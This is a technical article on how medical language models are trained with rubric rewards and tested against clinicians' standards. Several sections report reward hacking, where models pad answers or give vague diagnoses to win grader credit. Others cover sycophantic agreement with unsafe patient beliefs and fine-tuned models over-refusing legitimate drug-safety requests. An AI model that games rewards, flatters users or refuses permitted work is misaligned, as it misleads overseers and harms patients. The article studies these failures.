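Each token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so training makes answer A's opening words more likely along with its warning about warfarin. Omitting the INR check lowers answer A's advantage only if another answer scores higher by including it. The algorithm relies on many questions and samples to average out these errors in assigning credit.

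The update also has a limit. For each token, software computes r, the token's probability under the changing weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training then maximises the average, over all answers and tokens, of:

min( r × advantage, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × advantage )

The clip function keeps r between the two limits. If both ε values are 0.2, raising a token's probability in answer A by more than 20% brings no further gain until the model writes new answers. The same applies to lowering a token's probability in answer D by more than 20%. This limits how much one batch of scores can change the model.

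Grading eight answers to a question against 11 criteria takes 88 judgments, so developers want a grader model that is cheap to run and accurate. Lyu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with GPT-4.1 on 11,446 judgments. The 4-billion-parameter version agreed with GPT-4.1 on 76.4% of them, the 32-billion version on 87.6% and the 235-billion version on 87.9%. Lyu and colleagues chose the 32-billion version, which differed from GPT-4.1 on about one judgment in eight.

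### Two forerunners from 2025

Gunjal and colleagues showed that rubrics written by a language model can work as training rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% when trained with physicians' rubrics and 35.9% with rubrics that a language model wrote using a reference answer. When the rubrics were written without the reference answer, it scored 32.0%. It scored 23.9% when the reward was simply a grader's rating of each answer from 1 to 10.

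The researchers also removed the criteria about pitfalls to avoid, and the score stayed at 37.2%. Their explanation is that a language model is bad at predicting which mistakes another model will make, so its pitfall criteria penalise few real errors. A physician who knows that models overlook warfarin can write a better criterion, so the −10 points for answer D may still be useful.

*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a larger system from the Chinese company Baichuan. The developers fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on 2 million examples, about a fifth of them medical. They then used reinforcement learning in three stages, first on questions with one correct answer, then on open questions with rubrics, and finally on conversations with a simulated patient. A separate model wrote the rubrics as training went on. The final model scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench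 questions. At the time, GPT-5 was the only other model to score above 32.

The developers removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO. This division would give scores of 0.62, 0.60, 0.57 and 0.57 the same advantages as the four warfarin answers, even though the gaps between these scores are a tenth as large and might be only grading errors. Without it, the advantages for the warfarin answers are 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.2, and close scores lead to small updates.

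The developers also found that one grading prompt did not work for every criterion. On negative criteria, the grader often judged whether the answer was good instead of whether it contained the unwanted behaviour. This error could give answer D credit for behaviour that should lose it 10 points. The developers therefore wrote separate prompts for positive and negative criteria.

### Machine-drafted and physician-edited rubrics

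Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on several versions of their rubrics, sampling eight answers per question. The table gives the results on HealthBench and on two parts of LLMEval-Med, a benchmark made from real health records and expert-written cases.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Safety and ethics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 | 39.2 |
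| Machine-drafted | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 | 39.2 |
| Physician-edited | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 | 46.1 |
| Principle-based | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 | 42.2 |
| Principle-based, more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 | 44.7 |

Training with physician-edited rubrics raised the score on HealthBench Hard by 17.7 points, of which 16 came from the machine drafts and only 1.7 from the physicians' edits. The gain from the edits could be chance, because in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, HealthBench scores for a model of the same size varied by a point or two when the researchers repeated the training. The edits look more worthwhile on HealthBench as a whole, where they added 4.1 points to the 6.3 gained from the drafts.

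The table shows only the value of the editing. Physicians also contributed to the drafts, which were based on their choices between answers.

The safety score fell from 85.3 to 81.7 with the edited rubrics, though it stayed far above the original 66.1. Lyu and colleagues credit the physicians with making the model's triage more consistent, but this score doesn't support that. Perhaps the physicians removed general cautions that the safety test rewards. The drop could also be due to chance.

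Reasoning scores improved by 0 to 6.9 points, much less than safety scores. The team concludes that its method makes answers more helpful and safer but does little for multi-step reasoning. This seems plausible, because a rubric can reward a model for mentioning kidney function without teaching it to work out a difficult diagnosis.

Adding 16,872 questions with principle-based rubrics raised the HealthBench Hard score to 27.2. In a separate test with computing held fixed, the score rose as the number of different questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000, with the largest gains up to 5,000. New questions helped more than extra passes over old ones. At least by this measure, that favours the less laborious principles over careful editing. The same training raised a 30-billion-weight model's score from 15.0 to 33.4.

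### Higher scores, worse answers

Reward hacking occurs when a model in training gets higher rewards without getting better at what its developers wanted. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models did this by adding rare diseases to every case, or by giving diagnoses so vague that the grader matched them to many diseases. The developers penalised diagnoses that contradicted the correct one or basic medical knowledge, as well as diagnoses that matched most of the wrong alternatives listed in the original case.

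One cause of reward hacking in rubric-based training is a grader that gives credit too easily. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with a weak grader and a strong one, then had three more capable models check the results. Among criteria that the grader had just begun to credit, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the medical training run with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The most common mistake was giving full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion asked for both a warning about warfarin and an INR test, a grader making this mistake would accept the warning alone.

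A strong grader doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. Three judges who saw the rubric preferred the medical model trained with a strong grader to the original on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the points were for including something and only 8.6% were for being correct or leaving something out, so longer answers tend to score higher.

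*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes part of the damage to adding up rubric points. A correct decision about urgency may be worth no more than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to produce. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

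Training a 4-billion-weight model on summed rubric scores raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria, which physicians had validated and the training did not use. Its answers had become four times as long. When told only "My baby has a fever", the model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

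The paper's remedy is to group criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Points still add up across groups. If the warfarin rubric grouped its first three criteria (flagging the interaction, using kidney function and naming an alternative), A would keep 18 of its 20 points, while B and C would drop to 0. Answer D would lose its 6 points for kidney function but keep 2 for planning a clotting test, finishing above B and C. Putting all four criteria into one group would be worse. Each answer misses at least one criterion, so all four answers would score 0, their advantages would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from them. When the researchers put all of each rubric's criteria into a single group, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of their sets of sampled answers.

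Grouping the original criteria without rewording them raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting each group as one description and adding a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care, raised it to 36.8. Having the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall score raised it to 36.7. All these scores are well below the untrained model's 54.1. Halving the maximum answer length made almost no difference. A strong KL penalty restored the score, but only because it kept the model almost unchanged. The fine-tuned model from the same paper reached 66.3, higher than any model trained on rubric rewards.

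Lyu and colleagues trained a similar model on the same general kind of reward, so these findings raise the question of whether the gains they report came with a similar decline. Their safety results improved greatly on a different benchmark, which is evidence against a general decline. They also usually stopped within 20 training steps, whereas the model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained for 300, with most of its decline in the first 50. Scoring their models on the physicians' consensus criteria would show whether stopping early was enough to prevent the decline.

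Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training. The model writes ten answers to a question with the rubric in its prompt, and software measures how much the probability the model assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. A shrinking drop suggests that the model has learned the rubric. With the weak grader, the drop stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the stronger checkers' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. The method needs no outside grader, but it cannot detect a poor rubric.

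### Rewards that pull in different directions

Even accurate rewards can conflict. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba trains a medical model with several rewards at once. A preference model scores correctness and usefulness. Other rewards come from a fact-checker, the model's confidence in individual words, rubrics, users' ratings, and rules about format. Alibaba's annotators tended to prefer shorter answers when they judged correctness and longer ones when they judged completeness, so a model trained on a simple mixture of these judgments could learn that length is what matters. To prevent this, the team balances the lengths of the examples within each kind of judgment.

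Experts also found no clear difference in correctness between the two answers in up to half of the pairs. Developers usually throw such ties away. Alibaba keeps them and trains the preference model to give both answers nearly the same score. (The formula printed in the paper would push the scores apart, presumably by mistake.)

Adding the rewards together creates another difficulty, because a reward that ranges from −10 to 10 will dominate one that ranges from 0 to 1. Alibaba converts them all to a common scale, using statistics that stay fixed during training. As training proceeds, it raises the weights of objectives on which the model is weak or the risk is high, and lowers the weights of rewards that duplicate one another.

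None of this corrects a wrong reward. The judge in Alibaba's fact-checker detected only 34.55% of incorrect statements, and 55.88% of the statements it labelled incorrect were actually incorrect. With such a judge, a model could lose little reward for most of its false statements.

*RGPO* (Hsu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) multiplies scores instead of adding them. It selects examples of reasoning by the product of their scores for coverage, factual accuracy, and one minus redundancy. Leaving redundancy aside, an answer that scores 1 for coverage and 0.2 for accuracy has the same average, 0.6, as one that scores 0.6 on both, but their products are 0.2 and 0.36. Multiplying suits medicine, where thorough coverage does not make up for a dangerous error, though one mistaken low score from the grader can get a good answer rejected.

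*Baichuan-M2* handles length separately, adding a bonus of 4 divided by the square root of the answer's length in tokens, so that an answer of 400 tokens gets 0.2 and one of 1,600 gets 0.1. The bonus applies only when the group's rubric scores are already high and the answer does well enough within the group. Without these conditions, it would also reward answer C for stopping after its first warning. Answers became shorter while their HealthBench scores kept rising.

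### Revising an answer against a rubric

A developer can also use a rubric without training on it. Lyu and colleagues built a tool that turns their principles into a rubric for each new question, as in training, and gives it to the model, which revises its draft. For the woman on warfarin, a criterion about interactions could prompt the model to add the missing INR check to answer A. Revision raised HealthBench Hard scores for every model they tried. The gains levelled off after a few rounds, probably because the models could not fix the remaining errors even when a criterion pointed to them.

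Revision slows down every answer, whereas the work of training is done up front. A revised answer may also leave out whatever the generated rubric leaves out, such as a mention of warfarin.

Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, compared training a model with having it revise its answers. They used a database of drugs, diseases and their relations to score the model's answers for safety, made preference pairs from the scores, and repeatedly trained the model on those pairs. The score is a product, so a severe drug interaction brings it close to zero however good the rest of the answer is. Another copy of the starting model instead revised its answers up to three times whenever a rule-based checker found a problem.

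The trained model gave answers without safety violations in 90.8% of cases, 11.4 percentage points more than the revising model. That comparison is biased towards the trained model, because the scorer that counted the violations also selected the model's training pairs. A separate rule-based checker passed 86.4% of the trained model's answers, so the improvement wasn't limited to the scorer's ratings. But every case was synthetic, and the two models had different sources of safety information. The result shows that training can beat one simple form of revision, but not how it would compare with using a good rubric at answer time.

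### Choosing a method

Fine-tuning is the simplest method to run, and it is the sensible place to start when a developer has plenty of good answers, especially if the model can't yet write in the right format or approach the task properly. The developer should test the fine-tuned model on new questions, and on other medical tasks in case it has lost skills.

DPO makes sense when clinicians can say which of two answers is better but would struggle to explain why. It takes less compute than reinforcement learning because the answer pairs already exist. The two answers in each pair should be similar in length and style, and ideally differ only in the medical point at issue.

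When a question has one correct answer, such as a known diagnosis or the result of a dose calculation, a program can check it and a long rubric adds little. Rubrics are more useful for open questions in which several things have to be right together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study in which combining checkable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

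Reinforcement learning with rubrics carries the greatest risk of reward hacking, so it is worth using only with an accurate grader, substantial penalties for dangerous advice and a set of physicians' criteria held out from training. If the model's score on those criteria starts to fall, the developer should stop training, even if the reward is still rising.

A hospital that rents a model usually cannot change its weights, so revision is the practical choice. Revision also suits rules that change often or apply only locally. If the hospital restricts fosfomycin, its staff can add a line to the rubric the same day.

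## Testing a model against clinicians' standards

The physicians' criteria that a developer holds back from training are a small test. A hospital choosing between finished models needs a larger one, and usually starts from the scores developers publish. Those scores depend on which cases the developer chose, who wrote the criteria and which program applied them, as well as on the model.

### HealthBench Professional

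In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which applies HealthBench's rubric method to clinicians' own work. Physicians wrote the conversations, which cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. About a third came from red teaming, in which physicians looked for the models' weaknesses. The Decoder reports that OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

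Selecting more hard conversations for a test lowers scores. Suppose one conversation in ten is hard, and a model scores 40 on the hard ones and 80 on the rest, for an average of 76. If a developer samples the hard conversations at 3.5 times the rate of the others, they make up 28% of the test and the average falls to 69. A score on such a benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of how the model would do in ordinary use.

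At launch, GPT-5.4 running in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on OpenAI's benchmark, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 alone scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. So GPT-5.4 alone led the physicians by only 4.4 points, and the other 10.9 came with the clinicians' version and its literature search. The Decoder cautions that some of those 10.9 points could reflect how OpenAI built the benchmark.

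A score of 59.0 means that the answers earned 59% of the rubric points on average, not that 59% of them were right. Before the launch, physicians also tried the product on 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated all but about 28 of the answers (99.6%) safe and accurate. The two results are compatible because the everyday cases were easier and "safe and accurate" is a less demanding standard than a full rubric. A hospital would probably learn more from reading the roughly 28 failures, which neither percentage describes.

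### Raw and length-adjusted scores

To offset the advantage of longer answers, OpenAI now adjusts its scores for length. On HealthBench Professional the adjustment is:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

An answer shorter than 2,000 characters gains points by the same formula. The penalty per 500 characters is 2.99 on the original HealthBench and 3.92 on HealthBench Hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives both kinds of score for several models.

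| Model | Professional, adjusted | Professional, raw | Mean length (characters) | HealthBench, adjusted | HealthBench, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 56.5 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 62.4 | 3,618 | 57.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 64.1 | 3,228 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 68.2 | 3,185 | 58.3 | 56.9 |

The mean lengths are for HealthBench Professional, where GPT-6 Astra leads on both measures. Its answers there earned more points and were slightly shorter. On the original HealthBench, it leads only after the adjustment. Its raw score of 56.9 is below those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which wrote longer answers.

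The Decoder does not report whether the launch scores were raw or adjusted for length, but the adjustment is unlikely to reverse the product's lead over the physicians. Even an empty answer would gain only 5.9 points, so the physicians' adjusted score could be at most 49.6. The product's score would fall that low only if its answers averaged more than 5,000 characters, well above any average in the table. Comparing the product's 59.0 with Astra's 64.7 is less reliable because the product has its own search tools.

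OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench figures on September 22, nearly three weeks after publication, because it had misconfigured the original runs. Test settings can change a score even when the model's weights and the questions stay the same.

OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching its noise ceiling, the level at which the remaining lost points come more from grading errors and disputed criteria than from faults in the answers. Its adjusted scores for five recent models lie between 55.8 and 58.3. Such similar scores are consistent with a noise ceiling, but they could also mean that the models, which come from one company, have stalled because they share a weakness.

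### How far to trust the grader model

The original HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, as its grader. Borgohain and Mariathas report that it reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' judgments. F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" decisions that physicians agreed with and the share of physicians' "met" decisions that the grader also made. Macro F1 calculates this separately for "met" and "not met" and averages the two. This matters because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. A grader that always wrote "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44, the average of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

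Agreement between the grader and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement between physicians. This is decent evidence that GPT-4.1 can substitute for one more physician when a developer wants an average over thousands of answers. It doesn't show that the grader is right, because the same rate of agreement can have different causes. One physician may be more lenient than another about a missing blood test, but such differences partly cancel out over many graders. A single grader model applies the same biases to all five thousand answers, so if it accepts half-met criteria, models that tend to half-meet them rise in the ranking.

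Overall agreement can also hide a failure on the rare criteria that matter most. Suppose 2% of answers recommend trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole without mentioning warfarin. A grader that never notices the omission will still agree with physicians on 98% of its decisions about that criterion. Physicians are least consistent on the weakest answers, where help would be most useful. They disagreed on 38.5% of cases where the pass rate was below one half, but on only 1.9% where nearly every judgment was favourable.

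When the grader and the tested model come from the same developer, both may have learned from similar text and human preferences, so the grader may rate that model's phrasing as clearer than a rival's. A tester can measure this bias by having physicians and the grader score the same answers. If the grader gives the developer's model 60 where physicians give 55, and gives the rival 52 where physicians give 54, it has shifted the comparison by 7 points in favor of the developer's model. Regrading every answer with models from two other companies costs less than hiring physicians, but all three graders could favor the way language models write.

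Panels of language models look promising as graders. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Bedi and colleagues in which a jury of language models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, on a scale where 1 means identical scores, while clinicians reached 0.43 with one another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) offers a public set of cases for checking such judges. The set pools seven earlier studies and contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers by 160 clinicians and 9 AI models. Because it includes human answers, developers can also check whether a judge scores those answers lower than physicians do.

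### General models against clinical products

OpenAI's figures don't show whether a hospital should buy a specialised product at all. To test this, researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a tool from a clinical reference service, with three general models. Their study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The first test used 500 MedQA questions, written in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the second used 500 items from HealthBench. TechTarget reports the results in *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

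| System | Exam questions, % correct | HealthBench items, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Claude answered three more of the exam's 500 questions correctly than OpenEvidence did. Each score near 90% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way, so the two are effectively tied. Gemini's lead is too large to be due to chance. The HealthBench column can't be compared with OpenAI's own figures, in which newer models score below 60 on the full benchmark. The researchers must have selected or scored the items differently.

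Exam questions are also becoming less useful as a test. In September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's new Darwin model had answered all of MedQA correctly. The *Nature Medicine* result for OpenEvidence therefore describes a product the company has since improved, at least on this measure. A perfect score on published questions is also weak evidence of how a model would handle a new patient, because the questions and answers may have been in its training data.

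Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* reports that peer reviewers of the comparison pointed out that general models may have seen the benchmark answers in training. Three AI models had graded the answers, so the same exposure could have helped both the tested models and the judges. The researchers then added 100 questions based on physicians' real queries. Three clinicians from a pool of twelve rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system wrote it. The general models again did better than the clinical products, both on average and on most individual questions. The clinical products did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search.

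OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. Besides contamination, the company alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that before the paper appeared, the authors had asked for access to its system to power a competing product. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone replied that the team stands by the results and had disclosed relevant interests under the journal's policies. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce because the researchers published their rubric and some sample questions but not the full set. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models. None of its authors works for the company, but OpenEvidence helped design and run the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

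The results on the 100 blinded questions are the best evidence in this dispute, because contamination is unlikely to explain them. Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, also found them the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that a holistic judgment favours fluent, conversational answers, which general models are good at. None of the four criteria covered whether a reader could trace a statement to its source, though references are one reason Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, gave for preferring OpenEvidence. Rodman uses OpenEvidence for quick lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. The study gives a hospital good reason to doubt that a "clinical" label means better answers, but less reason to pick one particular system, since all five have probably changed by now.

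### What else could raise a score

A developer who trains a model on one group of physicians' rubrics and tests it on more rubrics from the same group may be measuring how well the model learned that group's habits. The experiment in which a model's HealthBench score rose while its answers got worse shows that this risk is real. OpenAI replies that gains on HealthBench Professional have predicted gains on its other held-out tests much better than gains on the older versions of HealthBench did. It also cites outside evaluations, including Stanford's MedHELM, that rank its models at the top. The first reply would be stronger if the held-out tests were public. The strength of the second depends on how separate those evaluations are from the training data.

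OpenAI has also run a comparison that depends less on detailed rubrics. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, and a separate panel compared them with answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in free ChatGPT. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated the model's answers higher for accuracy, communication and completeness, and the model missed fewer warning signs than the physicians did, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*. The company ran this test in-house and has not published it for outside review.

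The length adjustment only partly addresses the complaint about padding. In the warfarin rubric, the criterion for planning a clotting test is worth 2 of 20 points, or 10 on a scale of 100. At 1.47 points per 500 characters, those 10 points offset the penalty for about 3,400 extra characters. A model that adds a page of loosely relevant advice can still raise its score if the page happens to meet one more criterion. OpenAI does not mention the penalty in the models' prompts, so the prompts do not directly encourage this trade-off, but training on a similar reward could teach models to make it.

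The physicians' score of 43.7 may also understate what they know, because doctors seldom write long replies in a chat window. OpenAI conceded this about the original HealthBench, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* explains. In that work, physicians who wrote unaided scored lowest, yet they could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, so they evidently knew things that their unaided answers left out. By April 2025, the newest models outscored the physicians without any editing. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI gave physicians unlimited time and web access, which help with looking things up but not with guessing how much detail a rubric rewards. Format is probably less of a problem in the writing and documentation tasks, since physicians write notes every day. Separate scores for the three uses would show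 how much of the gap is due to format.

The red teaming presumably selected conversations that were hard for OpenAI's own models. If anything, this should have put those models at a disadvantage against physicians and rival models, so it is a weak explanation for their lead at launch. It matters more for progress over time, because a company that has studied where its models fail can fix those failures first, which raises the score faster than the quality of everyday answers.

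Averages also hide differences between fields. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) found 332 mental health conversations among HealthBench's 5,000. Of these 332, 26.8% were about postpartum depression, 4.5% about suicidal crisis and 0.9% about psychosis. That is only about three conversations about psychosis, so a model could mishandle all of them with almost no effect on its overall score.

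### A test a hospital could run

A hospital can avoid most of these problems by testing the model on a few hundred cases of its own. Staff should draw them from recent, unpublished questions, remove anything that identifies the patient, and keep them from the vendor and anyone who adjusts the system's instructions. They should sample ordinary cases at their usual frequency and put rare, dangerous ones in a separate set with its own results. Before anyone sees an answer, clinicians should write down what each case requires under local guidelines and which errors would be dangerous. For the woman on warfarin, one such error is recommending trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with no warning and no early INR check.

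Each system then answers every case, using the version and settings that clinicians would use in practice, and staff record the version and settings. Clinicians should also write some answers, in the form they would normally use, so that the systems' scores can be compared with human scores. Someone removes product names and telltale formatting and shuffles the answers, and three clinicians grade each one independently. A grader model can grade more cases once its scores match the clinicians' scores on a sample of each system's answers.

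Evaluators should count dangerous errors separately, so that good answers cannot offset them. A model may still make such errors even if a test finds none. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until p reaches roughly 3/n. After 100 cases with no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 such cases.

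For the ordinary scores, the hospital should subtract one system's score from the other's on each case and report the average difference with its 95% confidence interval:

average difference ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the differences) ÷ √n

Here n is the number of cases, however many clinicians graded each one. If the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, a lead of 4.2 points over 100 cases has an interval from −1.7 to 10.1, so the other system might be better. With 400 cases, the interval runs from 1.3 to 7.1. The hospital should keep the cases private and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, adding new cases each time in case the old ones have leaked.

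## Keeping to clinical goals in conversation

Tests built from written cases give the model all the facts at once and grade one reply, whereas in a consultation the facts arrive a few at a time, some never arrive, and the other person may argue. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) collected 2,437 real threads from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians answer the public, and compared models' replies with the physicians'. GPT-5 scored 41% on the opening questions, compared with 90% on MedQA's exam questions, and lost 11% of that 41% score by the third message. Claude Haiku lost 27.5% of its opening score.

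### Where information gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in everyday medical situations. For each situation, participants chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website.

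Given the full text of the ten scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. For people who consulted the same models, the figures were below 34.5% and below 44.2%. People without a model chose the right level of care about as often as those who consulted one, and named a relevant condition more often.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out relevant facts, and in nine of those 16 the person never added more information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but roughly half of these correct suggestions never reached the person's final answer. They were hard to pick out because only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were right. The advice also varied with wording. Two people described a bleed around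 the brain in very similar terms, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Because the researchers assigned the models at random, the experiment shows that access to these models did not help these people choose care. However, all three models date from 2024, and nobody in the study was actually ill. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people did. Their scores for naming conditions in each scenario were also unrelated to real people's scores. This result may still apply to newer models. Most newer tests of conversation use simulated or scripted patients, so they are weak evidence of how well a model gets facts from a frightened person.

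### Asking for missing information

If the junior doctor gives only the patient's age and symptoms, a good reply is to ask about her kidney function and current medicines before suggesting an antibiotic. There is no reason to ask about her family history, which would not change the choice.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, call a set of missing facts sufficient if knowing them would settle the answer, whatever their values, and define k as the size of the smallest such set. For the doctor's question k is at least 2, since neither the kidney result nor the list of medicines is enough alone. The researchers hid facts from problems in several fields and let models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, request them one at a time. The models detected that information was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with k = 2, their estimates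 were too low about four times as often as too high, and across the tests they often stopped requesting facts too early. In medical problems built from guideline decision trees, requesting facts in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually got every fact it needed.

A correct final answer can hide this failure. Huang and colleagues found that on MediQ, an older medical test, a model with 30 billion parameters got roughly 60% to 70% of cases right from the incomplete opening description alone.

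Developers can prompt a model to interview the patient. The prompt in *AIPatient Arena* (2026) tells the model to ask one question at a time, check whether it needs more information and finish early if it has enough. Developers can also reward good questions in training. In *KlinikeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model with a reward for the correct diagnosis, and another with a reward that also gave credit for the questions and examinations a clinician had listed for the case. The first reward does not penalize a model for guessing early if the guess is correct.

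The benchmark has 333 cases written by clinicians. A language model plays the patient, and the tested model has 32 turns to ask questions, use clinical tools and record a diagnosis. The tested model passes a case only if its diagnosis is right, its actions stay within set limits, and it has covered every required topic and used every required tool. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but passed only 29.4%, the highest pass rate of the 31 models. GPT-6 Astra diagnosed 87.4% correctly and passed 24.3%.

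Missed questions explain less of that gap than missed examinations and orders. Opus 5 covered 89.9% of the required topics on average. The median case has four required topics, so if the model covered each independently at that rate, it would cover all four about 65% of the time. It completed all the required tool steps in only 44.1% of cases. The scoring of questions is also harsh, because a topic counts only if the model asks about it, even when the patient has already given the answer.

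### Resisting a false premise or pressure

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated or implied view when the evidence contradicts it. A good reply corrects the mistaken premise, explains why it is wrong, and still helps with whatever the person legitimately needs.

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested language models with illogical requests. For each of 50 drugs, they asked for a persuasive letter saying that the brand-name version had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead, even though the two are the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied all 50 times, while Llama 3 8B did so 47 times and Llama 3 70B 29 times. Earlier work by the same group had found that these models could match the drugs' brand and generic names almost perfectly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why they complied.

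Telling the models that they could refuse raised refusals to 31 of 50 for GPT-4o and 32 for GPT-4. When the prompt also told them to recall how the two names were related, each refused and gave the right reason 47 times. Given the same combined prompt, Llama 3 8B refused 33 times without explaining the error, which leaves the user's false belief uncorrected. Chen and colleagues point out that such reminders also depend on someone knowing in advance which fact the model will need.

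The team then fine-tuned the two smallest models on 300 of these requests, paired with good refusals written by larger models. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 and Llama 3 8B's from 30 to 99. But when the researchers made 20 reasonable requests, half of them based on real drug recalls, the tuned models fulfilled only 15 and 12 respectively. The researchers consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. A hospital pharmacist trying to send out a genuine safety notice might disagree, although 20 requests are too few to estimate the refusal rate well.

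The user in that study asks only once, whereas *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) uses 600 scripted conversations in which a patient defends an unsafe belief over five messages, citing personal experience, then friends, then something read or watched, and finally demanding agreement. Across 20 models, the rate of unsafe agreement rose from 5.9% after the first message to 58.5% after the second and 75.7% after the last. The models did worst when patients played down symptoms that needed care. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most resistant, but it still agreed with the unsafe belief at least once in half of its conversations. An explicit instruction against sycophancy lowered unsafe agreement over whole conversations from 58.0% to 43.9%. The types of pressure always come in the same order, so the results can't show whether a cited article is more persuasive than a friend's opinion or just comes later.

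Most of those 20 models are small or old. Larger current models resist pressure better in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026), which applies five levels of pressure to questions about health records. At the strongest level, the user attributes a false claim to a doctor named in the record. Claude Opus 5 had a perfect score in all but one of 15 combinations of pressure and error type, and GPT-5.6 Sol also gave in occasionally. The test used only ten records, so it could easily miss a rare failure.

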